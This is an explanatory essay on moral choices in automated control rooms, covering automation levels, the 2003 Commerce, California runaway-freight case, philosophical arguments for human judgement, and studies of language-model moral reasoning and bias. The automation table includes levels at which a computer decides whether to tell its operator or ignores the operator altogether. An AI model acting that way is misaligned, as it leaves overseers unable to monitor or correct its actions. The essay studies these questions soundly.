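# Human moral judgement in automated control rooms: the arguments, the evidence and the designs

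## What moral choices arise in a control room?

In a control room, a few people supervise a large technical system that is mostly out of their sight, such as a power grid, a railway, a dam, a region's airspace or a city's ambulances. Sensors send measurements to screens in the room, and the staff send commands back to switches, valves, signals or crews. The operator is the person at the control desk who supervises the system and can act on it. Railways call this person a dispatcher, and air traffic services use the term controller.

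*Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a thesis on Nordic power-grid operation, treats a control room as a combination of people, technology and organisation in which a change to one part disturbs the others. At a national grid operator, balancing engineers keep the grid's frequency within limits, switching engineers reroute power for maintenance or after a large disturbance, analysts recalculate how much power the lines can safely carry, and an engineer on duty oversees the whole operation. Svensson describes decision-making as the operators' primary task. The decisions are difficult because time is short, the situation keeps changing while the operator thinks, and the effects of an action often show up late.

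Most of these decisions are technical, but some are also moral. When a grid is close to collapse, its operators may have to shed load, which means cutting power to some customers to stop the whole grid from failing. Some of those customers may depend on electric ventilators.

### How much the machine does

Machines do part of the work in every modern control room. Engineers use the term "level of automation" to describe how much of the sensing, analysis, choice and action the machine performs. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in 1978. Shneiderman (2020) reprints it in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* to criticise it. Load shedding can illustrate each level.

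| Level | What happens when the grid must shed load |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator picks the districts and cuts the power without help |
| 2 | The computer lists every district that could lose power |
| 3 | The computer shortens the list to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one district |
| 5 | The computer cuts off the recommended district if the operator approves |
| 6 | The computer cuts it off unless the operator vetoes the plan within a set time |
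| 7 | The computer cuts it off and then tells the operator |
| 8 | The computer cuts it off and tells the operator only on request |
| 9 | The computer cuts it off and decides for itself whether to tell the operator |
| 10 | The computer does everything and ignores the operator |

A person is *in the loop* when they must approve each action, as at level 5, and *on the loop* when the machine acts unless they stop it, as at level 6. If the operator is busy with another alarm and doesn't respond to a proposed power cut, the district keeps its power at level 5 and loses it at level 6. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes the crucial distinction as whether human approval is part of the decision or the human can only override it.

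Sharma and Pursiainen match each arrangement to a type of work on the grid. They would leave the person out of the loop where the system must balance load within milliseconds, because nobody can react that fast. They think a person on the loop suits steady operation and predicting maintenance needs. They want a person in the loop when restoring service after a failure, since a mistake there can do serious harm. For crises they add a role they call human-in-command, in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for escalation, and the machine works within them.

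However, a single number describes a whole system only crudely. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore distinguishes types of automation as well as levels. Its model has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A control room can automate the acquisition of information almost completely and still leave the choice of action to a person.

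Much of the artificial intelligence (AI) now entering control rooms provides analysis and advice. Electricity companies use it to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit hold back wider use. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support grid operators in real time. In September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration launched a system that helps air traffic controllers with flight routes, though controllers still make the final decision, according to WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026). *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (Broderick, 2026) reports that the agency had taken its AI system nationwide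 by 11 November.

Critics of this vocabulary distrust phrases like "final decision". Shneiderman objects that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, and he treats the two as separate quantities. For example, a surgical robot automates a great deal while giving the surgeon finer control than a hand could, but an airbag is fully automated and gives the driver no control. Sheridan also remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

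The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" also reveal little about what a person can do, according to *Humanwashing* (2026). The paper separates a control loop, through which a person's action changes the system, from an information loop, through which the person learns what the system is doing. An operator can be able to change the system but have little information about what it is doing.

### Facts, values and moral trade-offs

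A moral trade-off is a choice in which every option harms or risks harming someone, so facts alone do not settle it. A moral judgement is a conclusion about what ought to be done, reached by reflection or intuition. Intuition here means a judgement that arrives quickly, without steps the person can report.

Suppose two emergency dispatchers have one ambulance and two calls. One thinks the nearer patient is having a heart attack, and the other thinks it is indigestion. They disagree about a fact, and a doctor at the scene could tell them who is right. Now suppose they agree on all the facts, including each patient's chance of survival, but one wants to send the ambulance to a child with a poor chance and the other to an old man with a good one. More measurements will not settle this disagreement, because it is about how much a patient's age and chance of survival should each count.

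Intuitions can be about facts or about values. An experienced operator may sense that a pressure reading is wrong, or may feel that it would be indecent to cut off the same village twice in a week. The difference matters for automation because better sensors and models can correct the first hunch but help much less with the second. In a real emergency the two get mixed up. A wrong belief about the facts can hide a trade-off from the people making it, or lead them to see one that does not exist.

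### The runaway cars at Commerce

On 20 June 2003 a string of freight cars ran away from a railroad yard in Montclair, California, and control room staff had to decide where to send it. The only automation that mattered was the remote control of the track switches. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Railroad Accident Brief*, adopted in April 2004, reconstructs the events.

A Union Pacific crew brought 31 cars weighing a total of 3,881 tons to Montclair. Nearly all the cars carried lumber or paper. The crew uncoupled its locomotives without setting the handbrakes because a second crew was about to attach a locomotive at the other end. The air brakes held the cars at first, but the second crew began to release the brakes before its locomotive had arrived, and the cars started to roll downhill.

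At about 11:33 an engineer telephoned the dispatcher and reached voicemail, so he switched to the emergency radio channel. By 11:34 the cars were on the main track, which ran downhill from there towards Los Angeles with only short level stretches. Dispatching staff in San Bernardino expected the cars to come slowly to a stop. Between 11:40 and 11:42 a manager asked whether to send a locomotive after them. The chief dispatcher, who feared a collision, told him to wait and had him reset the switch at Montclair in case the cars rolled back into the yard, but by then they were well on their way in the other direction.

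The office could still choose where the cars went, because it set the main-track switches remotely. The NTSB describes five routes, and each put somebody at risk.

| Route | Who or what stood at risk |
|---|---|
| A branch line leaving the main track at milepost 11.4 | People on two tracks of another railroad, which the branch crosses and which carried fast freight and passenger trains |
| Main track No. 2, from near milepost 7.1 | The crew of a 93-car train with hazardous materials, including liquefied petroleum gas and chlorine residue, and anyone near a head-on collision with it |
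| Main track No. 3, from the same point | A railroad crew at work on the track and, had the crew not been there, a fuel storage facility farther on |
| Main track No. 1, straight ahead | Passengers on a Metrolink commuter train, and the railroad's Los Angeles yard |
| House Track No. 4, a sidetrack in the City of Commerce | Residents beside the line, if the cars derailed and left the railroad's land |

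At 11:47 the chief dispatcher asked whether House Track No. 4 was empty, and it was. At 11:50 he decided to use it, saying, "We're gonna go into Track 4, there's no place else to go." A superintendent agreed a minute later. The chief dispatcher told investigators that four tracks ran side by side at that point, which gave the cars a wide strip of railroad land to derail on. The NTSB's account of the discussion does not mention the houses.

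The cars reached the sidetrack at 11:58, after about 28 miles and 24 minutes on the main track. The switch was safe at 15 mph, but the cars had at one point reached a calculated 95 mph. Twenty-eight of the 31 derailed, and four of those left the railroad's land and struck homes. The wreck destroyed three houses, damaged five more and left 13 people with minor injuries, but nobody died. About 150 people had to leave the area because of broken gas and water lines.

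The office made its choice with large gaps in what it knew:

- **The gradient.** The staff did not know how steep the main track was, and the chief dispatcher did not know which way it sloped.
- **The number of cars.** Crew members said that they had broadcast it by radio, possibly while the dispatcher had her headset off to alert a manager.
- **The speed.** A track worker's estimate of 50 or 60 mph came in at 11:52, after the decision. An automatic detector beside the track broadcast 86 mph at 11:54.
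- **The passenger train.** The managers believed it to be about two miles beyond Commerce. It was about 13 miles away.

Some of these factual errors and gaps directly affected the moral choice. With 13 miles to work with, the office might have been able to get the commuter train out of the way, although the runaway cars would still have been heading for the yard. With a chart of the gradients, the staff would have known not to spend the first minutes waiting for the cars to stop. The investigators worked out the top speed from times and distances between control points on the line, so the staff could probably have made a rough estimate on the day, and a computer with the same data could have produced one immediately.

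Accounts differ on how far the managers understood that they were choosing where the cars would wreck. According to the NTSB, they knew that the cars would probably derail at the switch because of their speed. Three days after the accident, railroad officials told the press that the dispatchers had thought the cars were slow enough to divert without derailing, and had learned the true speed only two or three minutes before the derailment, too late to change the route back. The Los Angeles Times' *Train's Speed at Issue* reported the officials' account, but also that a Union Pacific engineer did not believe it, saying that sensors along the track report speeds to the dispatchers.

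The NTSB's account deserves more weight because it followed months of investigation and the office's radio traffic was on tape. Its times are also hard to reconcile with the railroad's version, since the track worker's speed estimate arrived six minutes before the derailment and was already far above 15 mph. The switch moved the same way in both accounts, but they differ on what the managers believed. On the NTSB's account, the managers expected a wreck and chose where it should happen, knowingly making a moral trade-off. If the press account is right, they thought they had found a route that would hurt no one, and their mistake was purely factual.

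Some railroad union members told reporters that the dispatchers should have used a siding at Santa Fe Springs, away from homes. The railroad replied that the yard there held hazardous materials and fuel containers, and that a derailment could have harmed far more people. This was a factual dispute about what a derailment would have done, and the NTSB's brief does not address it.

Nobody warned the residents. A railroad spokesman said the company had alerted emergency authorities about 20 minutes before the derailment but could not say which ones, and city officials denied hearing anything, as Bridges (2003) reported for the Associated Press. The NTSB's findings support the city. Supervisors at the dispatching centre told investigators they were unsure whether the cars would stop, reverse or derail, so they went on gathering information and did not notify local authorities. This failure is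 harder to excuse than the choice of track. Every route exposed someone to danger, but warning the people of Commerce would have imposed little on anyone else, and there were still eight minutes in which to do it after the track was chosen.

Luis Vasquez, who lost his home, told the Associated Press, "It may have been right for them, but not for me." He did not dispute that the other routes could have been worse. Even the best available choice can leave the person it harms with a complaint, especially when nobody warned him.

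### The designer, the rulebook and the desk

The chief dispatcher made the most visible choice that day, but other people's earlier choices had helped decide who would be in danger. Similar sidings had a derail, a device that guides stray cars off the rails before they reach the main track, but Union Pacific had not fitted one at the end of the Montclair siding. Whoever decides where to put derails also decides which neighbours and passengers to protect, usually years before an accident and without knowing who the victims would be. After the accident, the railroad fitted derails at Montclair and at every siding where cars might stand on a slope of 0.5 per cent or more. That engineering threshold also sets how much risk the people below a gentler slope must accept.

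Moral choices also arise when a company writes and enforces its rules. Union Pacific's rules already required crews to set handbrakes before detaching a locomotive. Crews at Montclair had skipped this step before, and supervisors knew about the practice. The NTSB found that the unsecured cars were the probable cause of the accident and that the railroad's failure to enforce its own rules contributed to it. Afterwards the company gave every dispatcher a flowchart for runaway cars that requires them to notify local emergency services promptly. This is an advance rule, a moral choice that someone makes before the event and writes into a procedure or a program. The next chief dispatcher will not have to decide under pressure whether to warn residents while it is still unclear what the cars will do, a decision the San Bernardino office got wrong.

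Operators make the choices that the designer and the rulebook leave open. In Commerce they left a lot open, since there were five routes and no written guidance on how to weigh the risk to a train crew against the risk to a street of houses. The operator knows more than the designer did about where people are on the day, but the designer has more time to think and can ask the people who will live with the result.

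Automation tends to move moral choices away from the control desk. One interviewee at a grid operator told Svensson that people now normally act close to the hour of operation, but that with upcoming automation they will decide earlier, because deciding what goes into the calculation algorithms will matter more. Someone still has to decide what loss of supply is acceptable, and for whom. That person may be a programmer or planner who does not think of the task as a moral one and is not at work when the power goes off.

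### Must a person make the choice?

A 2025 review of research on control-room automation examines whether fully autonomous decisions are, or should be, inevitable, or whether designers can build systems that keep operators actively involved. The reviewers began with more than 1,200 search results and kept 85 publications, from fields including aviation, energy and emergency response. They recommend that machines handle routine and data-heavy work while people keep the critical decisions. They argue that people should never fully delegate the allocation of scarce resources in a crisis to a machine, because it means weighing competing priorities that reflect social values. However, they concede that full autonomy may come if machines keep improving.

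The reviewers' own evidence makes these two positions even harder to reconcile. They cite findings that people and reliable automation perform better together as the degree of automation rises, and they accept that human intervention can make results worse at that point. They also argue that machines now rival or surpass people at things people were traditionally thought to do better, including perception, flexibility, judgement and reasoning. Yet they maintain that machines lack the intuition and moral reasoning that hard cases demand. They offer little to show that these abilities are an exception, or that operators' intuitions in such cases are any good.

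If dividing scarce power or ambulances involves values, and people should settle questions of value, then people must set the priorities. But they could do so in a rulebook, months earlier, and leave a machine to apply them. To show that an operator must decide during the crisis takes a further argument, such as that nobody writing the rules could have foreseen the case, or that the people who suffer are owed a decision by someone who has considered their situation.

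The reviewers also want to keep people involved for accountability, so that someone can answer when a decision does harm. They treat this argument and the claim about moral reasoning as supporting the same conclusion in the same way, but only the claim about moral reasoning depends on people judging well, or at least better than the machine. An experiment could in principle refute that claim. The accountability argument could hold even if the operator judges worse than the machine, but anyone who relies on it then has to say how much additional harm they would accept in order to have a person decide.

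## Why might some decisions need human moral judgement?

Philosophers have offered five main reasons for leaving a moral decision to a person even when a machine could make it. Many of them had autonomous weapons in mind, which choose and attack targets without an operator. Someone who deploys a weapon means to harm its targets, whereas an operator in a control room harms some people while trying to protect others, so an argument about weapons may not carry over. Three jobs can serve as tests:

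- An ambulance dispatcher has one ambulance and two patients who need it.
- A dam engineer can open the gates and flood a few farms, or keep them shut and accept a small chance that the dam will fail above a town.
- A grid operator has to cut power to one of two districts, and people in both depend on electric ventilators.

The five arguments also differ in what they require of the person, including whether that person has to judge well.

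| Argument | What the person has to contribute | Must the person judge well? |
|---|---|---|
| No set of rules captures morality | Sound judgement where the rules give out | Yes, or at least better than the machine |
| Moral decisions call for the right reasons | Moral motives | Partly: the motives must be good, but the results may be worse |
| Some options are neither better, worse nor equal | A commitment to one of them | Only in recognising such a case |
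| Someone must be answerable | Enough understanding and control to answer fairly | No |
| Harm by a machine's decision offends dignity | Serious thought about the people at risk | No |

### Judgement without a rulebook

John McDowell made the classic case against moral rulebooks in his 1979 paper "Virtue and Reason", arguing that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy went further with moral particularism, the view that moral judgement does not rest on general principles, because a consideration that favours an act in one situation can count against it in another.

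Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned this idea against autonomous weapons in 2015. In *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), the philosopher John Danaher sets out their argument in three steps:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can do that.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

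A power company's rules might spare districts with hospitals and rotate power cuts among the rest. One night, the next district in the rotation has opened a school gym to people whose homes have flooded. The operator sees at once that cutting its power would be wrong, although the rules do not mention shelters. The company can add shelters to the rules afterwards, but the next case the rules don't cover will probably involve something else.

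Danaher disputes the first step, arguing that a programmer need not write down any moral principles because a machine can infer patterns from many sample cases. Purves and his co-authors doubt that a computer could ever have what judgement requires. They do not say whether this is consciousness, practical wisdom or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together. Danaher distrusts claims that something is impossible in principle for artificial intelligence, because they tend to turn out false.

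The argument still applies to automation that only follows fixed rules, which is common in control rooms. A relay that disconnects a fixed list of power lines when the grid's frequency drops cannot take account of the shelter. For systems that learn, the argument's strength depends on how well they judge, which researchers have begun to measure.

### How AI moral judgements compare with people's

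Most of the tests use large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. A model's moral ratings can correlate highly with people's and still differ from them, because a correlation shows only that two sets of ratings rise and fall together. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an early test in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rated 464 moral scenarios, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues also found a high correlation when they compared two OpenAI models with the average ratings of 940 people, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The models rated bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

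Language models can reach the same moral verdicts as people while attributing different motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave five models and two groups of people a story about a doctor who knows of fraudulent billing. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Both people and models rated the doctor more favourably for reporting it. But people suspected the reporting doctor of more hostility and did not think the doctor cared more about helping others. Every model rated the reporting doctor's wish to help as stronger, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale. If a model links the same verdict to different motives, its verdicts may stop matching people's when the case changes. This supports the argument in *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar)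 that a test of moral competence has to examine more than verdicts.

In other studies, people rate the answers. In one, 900 people judged advice on 50 dilemmas, written by either GPT-4o or Kwame Anthony Appiah, the New York Times ethics columnist. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. Style may explain some results of this kind, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues about an earlier experiment that compared ChatGPT's answers with undergraduates' answers.

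Readers also react to who they think wrote the answer. The hardest dilemmas in *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) included whether to push a person off a footbridge to save five others. In these cases, participants agreed more with justifications from the newer of two GPT-3.5 models than with those from people. But they tended to agree less when they believed an AI had written the text, although they identified the source correctly only 64 to 71 per cent of the time. Such ratings are useful evidence of whether residents would accept a machine's explanation for a power cut, but much weaker evidence of whether the machine cut power to the right district.

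Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, tried to measure the reasoning itself. They used dilemmas for which philosophers had written marking schemes listing what a good analysis should mention. When models wrote their own marking schemes for 100 cases, three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points and raised many relevant points that the philosophers had left out. This is good evidence that models can identify moral considerations. It is weaker evidence that they can weigh them, because four small models covered 81 to 86 per cent in the same test, even though their ordinary answers to the dilemmas scored below 60. The dam engineer already knows that both the farms and the town matter, but has the difficult task of deciding how much risk to the town justifies flooding the farms.

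The sceptical studies mostly concern this second ability. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models favour inaction even more than people do. That preference would be dangerous on a failing grid, where doing nothing can black out a whole region. The study also found that models' answers shift with the yes-or-no wording of the question, as PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* explains. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that answers changed when "Case 1" and "Case 2" were simply relabelled "(A)" and "(B)". A grid operator would not want the choice of district to depend on how the software labelled the options.

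A model's stated reasons also sometimes do not fit its choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and graded the answers on Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The top two stages, which appeal to abstract principles, made up 86 per cent of the answers, compared with about 20 per cent for people. But some models gave these justifications for choices that matched a lower stage. The largest models trained for reasoning did this least, so the problem may shrink as models improve. All the models in these studies now have stronger successors.

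A bigger limitation is that the researchers give the model a ready-made dilemma, a practice that Kilov, Hendy and colleagues criticise in *Discerning What Matters*. In a control room, somebody first has to notice the dilemma. At Commerce, nobody mentioned the houses in the recorded discussion of where to send the runaway cars. Machines may help people notice such things. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, found that leading models typically ranked among the best quarter of human annotators at spotting moral content in texts, and missed far less of it than people did. A model that alerted the dispatchers to the homes beside Track 4 would have helped them without making any decision.

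These studies weaken the claim that only a person can take in the moral features of a situation. They do not yet show that a machine can be trusted with the decision, and a machine could agree with the average person and still be wrong. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities made a similar case in *Nature* in 2026. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they think a model needs to do more than give plausible advice before anyone relies on it to allocate organ transplants.

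### Acting for the right reasons

Suppose a machine learned to choose exactly as a good person would. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would still object to letting it decide who dies:

1. Anyone who makes a life-or-death decision should make it for the right moral reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons, even when it does what those reasons recommend.
3. Therefore there is a moral objection to letting a machine make such decisions, however good its choices are.

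Three philosophers compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who follows the laws of war but cannot appreciate the moral reasons behind them. Many people would object to an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers, even if they behaved correctly. The philosophers accept that a machine's advantages could outweigh this objection, for example if it made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers do.

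The people at risk may care much more about those mistakes than about anyone's reasons. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a weapon without moral reasons that picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. A civilian nearby has good grounds to prefer the weapon. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, adds that real soldiers do not necessarily act from ideal motives. Residents near the dam would presumably also prefer a program without moral concern that opens the gates in time to a caring engineer who opens them too late.

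But motives can matter to the people affected even when the outcome is right. The dispatcher might send the ambulance to the patient with the better chance, but only because he despises the other patient's neighbourhood. The other patient's family would have a fair complaint, even though a decent dispatcher would have made the same choice. A program has no contempt for anyone, but machines that learn from human data can reproduce human prejudices, as Ruth Chang points out in *Human in the Loop!*. Replacing the dispatcher may therefore not remove the unfairness.

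Having a person at the desk also does not guarantee that the right reasons play a part in a decision. A grid operator who works down a list because the manual requires it is not weighing anyone's interests, though the people who wrote the list may have weighed them carefully. If their reasons justify what the operator does, they also seem to justify using a machine that applies the same list.

### Hard choices and commitment

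Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a reason for involving people that does not depend on rules or motives. She thinks that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Usually each is better in some respects. A small improvement shows the difference between parity and equality. If cutting off either district were equally bad, shortening one of the cuts by a minute would settle the choice, but if the two cuts are on a par, it may not. Standard decision theory does not allow for parity because it scores every option on a single scale, where one score must be higher than, lower than or equal to another.

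Her argument for human involvement runs roughly as follows:

1. Some options are on a par.
2. Choosing well between them means committing to one, and neither a calculation nor a coin toss can replace the commitment.
3. A machine cannot commit.
4. Therefore a person should make the choice.

For Chang, committing to an option means putting yourself behind it and so making it more valuable. The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, gives her example of choosing a partner. If Tom, Dick and Harry are on a par, committing to Harry makes him the best person to spend your life with. You could instead drift into a relationship with Harry, and then he would remain on a par with the others.

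In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the student newspaper Cherwell, Chang warns that forcing a ranking on such options distorts values, and that machines which act on the ranking at scale will be misaligned with our values. She wants machines to recognise hard choices and present them to people, and her team is developing software for this, according to *The Parity Model* from Oxford's Faculty of Law. However, Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify options that no common measure can rank, and that putting a human in the loop is a limited fix.

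Even if Chang is right about parity, an operator's commitment differs from a choice of partner because other people bear the consequences. A grid operator who commits to protecting one district gives the other district's residents no new reason to accept the loss. They might prefer a lottery, which gives both districts the same chance. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, cites the legal scholars Perry and Zarsky, who argue that public institutions should sometimes draw lots when the claims are evenly balanced and time is short. Chang rules out a coin toss only on the basis of how the options compare. Her wording allows one for other reasons, such as saving time, and operators often have very little.

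People with a better right than the operator to make a commitment can also make it in advance. A city council could decide to protect water treatment before commuter rail, defend that priority in public and lose an election over it. Chang's argument therefore applies to the operator only when a hard choice comes up that such priorities do not cover.

In such a case neither option is better, so the operator has no right answer to find, but they do need to recognise that the options are on a par. An operator who mistakes an ordinary choice for a hard one may commit with great conviction to the worse option.

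### Someone to answer for the decision

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. When an ordinary machine causes harm, we trace the fault to its designers, owners or operators because they control how it works. He argued that we can't do this fairly when a machine has learned its behaviour from experience. We must then either accept harms for which nobody is responsible or give up the machines. Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in 2007 and concluded that armies should not use them. In general terms, the argument is:

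1. Some decisions are so serious that someone must be answerable for them.
2. People are answerable for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
3. Nobody has enough control over a machine that learns and acts on its own.
4. Therefore people should not leave such decisions to such a machine.

Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Sven Nyholm argues that people can answer for machines they supervise, much as they do for people under their direction. Daniel Tigard argues that if no human is at fault and a machine cannot be, there is nobody we ought to blame, so nothing is missing. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon) traces part of the dispute to a much older one about how far responsibility depends on attitudes like resentment. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) replies to Sparrow that responsibility is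 not the crucial question even in war.

What people want from a responsible person also matters. A European Commission expert group on driverless vehicles distinguished five possible responsibility gaps, which Danaher summarises. There may be nobody to explain the harm, to take the blame, to pay for the damage, to have a duty to prevent it, or to cultivate a sense of responsibility for what machines do. Suppose software opens the dam's gates by mistake and floods the farms. The dam's owner can compensate the farmers and explain what happened, and the law can give the owner a duty to prevent a repeat. None of this requires an engineer to have made the decision. Blame is still hard to assign, though, and people disagree about how much good it does.

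An engineer who opens the gates too early can explain why, face the farmers and lose the job over it. But the engineer is accountable only if they understood the situation and could have acted differently; otherwise, the owner has merely provided someone to blame.

Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps are worth having because of tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision sacrifices one of them. People cope by denying the conflict, by passing the decision to someone else, or by making it and living with the result. Those who make it may suffer guilt and unfair punishment. Passing it on only moves the suffering to another person, and Danaher gives the example of the moderators who review disturbing posts for Facebook. Machines, as far as anyone knows, do not suffer in this way. If a machine made the tragic choice and society accepted that nobody was to blame,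 no one would have to suffer for it.

Ezio Di Nucci objects that people remain responsible for decisions they hand over, so hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are still responsible for the division. Danaher replies that choosing an arbitrator is separate from making the arbitrator's ruling, and that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic outcome.

His proposal best suits ambulance dispatchers, because they may face such choices repeatedly and have little chance to escape them. He requires that the system be reliable and take account of the moral trade-off, and that people openly discuss beforehand whether the choice really is tragic. He also suggests insurance funds for people the machine harms.

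He is less convincing when he says an opaque system can be an advantage because it hides the trade-off. If a power cut killed someone on a ventilator, the family could not learn whether the system had accounted for ventilators, and the company would not know what to fix. Tragic choices also often follow from ordinary failures. At Commerce, somebody may deserve blame for not setting the handbrakes, even if nobody does for the choice of track.

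### Dignity

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to delegate the authority to kill to machines. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised similar concerns in a report to the Human Rights Council in 2013. He wanted a human being to make the decision to use lethal force and to take in what each death costs. Their concern about dignity comes down to this:

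1. Respect for a person's dignity requires that whoever decides to kill or gravely harm them first considers them as a human being.
2. A machine can process data about people but cannot consider them in this way.
3. Therefore leaving the decision to a machine violates their dignity, even if a person would have chosen the same.

It is hard to say what a victim loses by being killed by a machine rather than a human. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, admit that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much which one kills a soldier. They also ask whether the complaint applies equally to long-distance weapons guided by humans. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow finds that other criticisms fail to prove autonomous weapons unethical in every use, and looks to the foundations of just war theory to explain why they still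 seem wrong. He has also argued that deploying them shows disrespect because so many people find the idea revolting, but that reason would weaken if people got used to them.

In control rooms, the dignity argument depends on how close the operator is to the people at risk. An ambulance dispatcher may have heard both callers and can think about each patient as a person. The dam engineer may know the farmers by name. The grid operator sees lines, loads and perhaps a count of ventilator users. If dignity requires attention to each individual, a human who cuts power to 40,000 homes violates it just as a machine would. If it requires only that someone take the residents' interests seriously, the people who write a load-shedding plan could do so months in advance.

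The harm also differs from a weapon's, because a weapon is aimed at its victim, while nobody cuts the power in order to hurt ventilator patients. It may still be insulting to learn that a machine switched off your electricity without any human having thought about you. But you would have much the same complaint if a human had approved the cut without looking, so this is a stronger argument for paying real attention to the people at risk than for merely having a person present.

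### Regret after a justified harm

Bernard Williams thought that when someone rightly overrides an obligation, something of it can remain, which philosophers call a moral remainder. Danaher explains this by comparing conflicts of belief with conflicts of desire. If you believe that you married on a Friday and learn that it was a Saturday, the false belief disappears. If you want both a holiday in Aruba and a summer in New York, choosing Aruba doesn't stop you wanting New York. Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may rightly feel that they owed something to the one who died.

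In later work on moral luck, Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel worse than a bystander would, because he is connected to the death in a way that the bystander is not, and we would think less of him if he quickly shrugged it off.

This is a reason to want decision-makers who can feel regret. An engineer who regrets flooding the farms is more likely to visit the farmers, see that they get help and look for a way to avoid doing it again. Regret can also stop an operator from treating the next sacrifice as routine. But regret comes too late to improve the decision that caused it, and an operator who dreads it may put off a power cut until the whole grid fails. Some people also suffer badly from regret, which is part of Danaher's case for machines. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser acknowledge that neither a machine nor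 a sociopath would suffer from making hard moral choices, but they still conclude that society should give such choices to people who are reasonably capable of making them.

A moral remainder also calls for actions, and the person who made the decision need not take all of them. A power company can apologise, pay compensation and lend out batteries for ventilators, whether an operator or a program chose which district to cut off. If the program chose, the manager who put it into service has reason to feel something like the lorry driver's regret. But the manager will feel it only if somebody reports how the power cut affected people in the district, not just that the grid stayed up.

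## When can an operator's intuition be trusted?

If no set of rules can capture morality, someone has to judge well in the cases the rules don't cover. An operator in an emergency seldom has time to reason through a case, so that judgement will often be an intuition. Psychologists have studied professional intuition for decades and largely agree on when it deserves trust, but most of their evidence concerns intuitions about facts. It is still disputed how far the same criteria apply to intuitions about what is right.

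### Deciding without comparing options

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein studied whether people make decisions during a fire the way textbooks describe, by listing the options, scoring each on several criteria and picking the highest total. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 fire officers who had an average of 23 years' experience. The officers recounted 32 difficult incidents, and the researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. At 127 of these, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and did what usually works in it. Officers compared options at fewer than one point in eight, and they rarely felt that they were making decisions.

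Klein named this process recognition-primed decision-making. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, describes three levels of it:

1. The commander recognises a typical situation. The recognition brings with it a goal, the signs to watch, an expectation of what will happen next and a usual course of action, which the commander takes.
2. If events contradict the expectation, the commander looks for another explanation of what is going on.
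3. If the action itself seems doubtful, the commander imagines carrying it out. The commander goes ahead if it works in imagination, alters it if it nearly works, and otherwise turns to the next idea.

One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the heart of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house grew intensely hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was happening but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and his co-authors think he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit the pattern of the house fires he knew.

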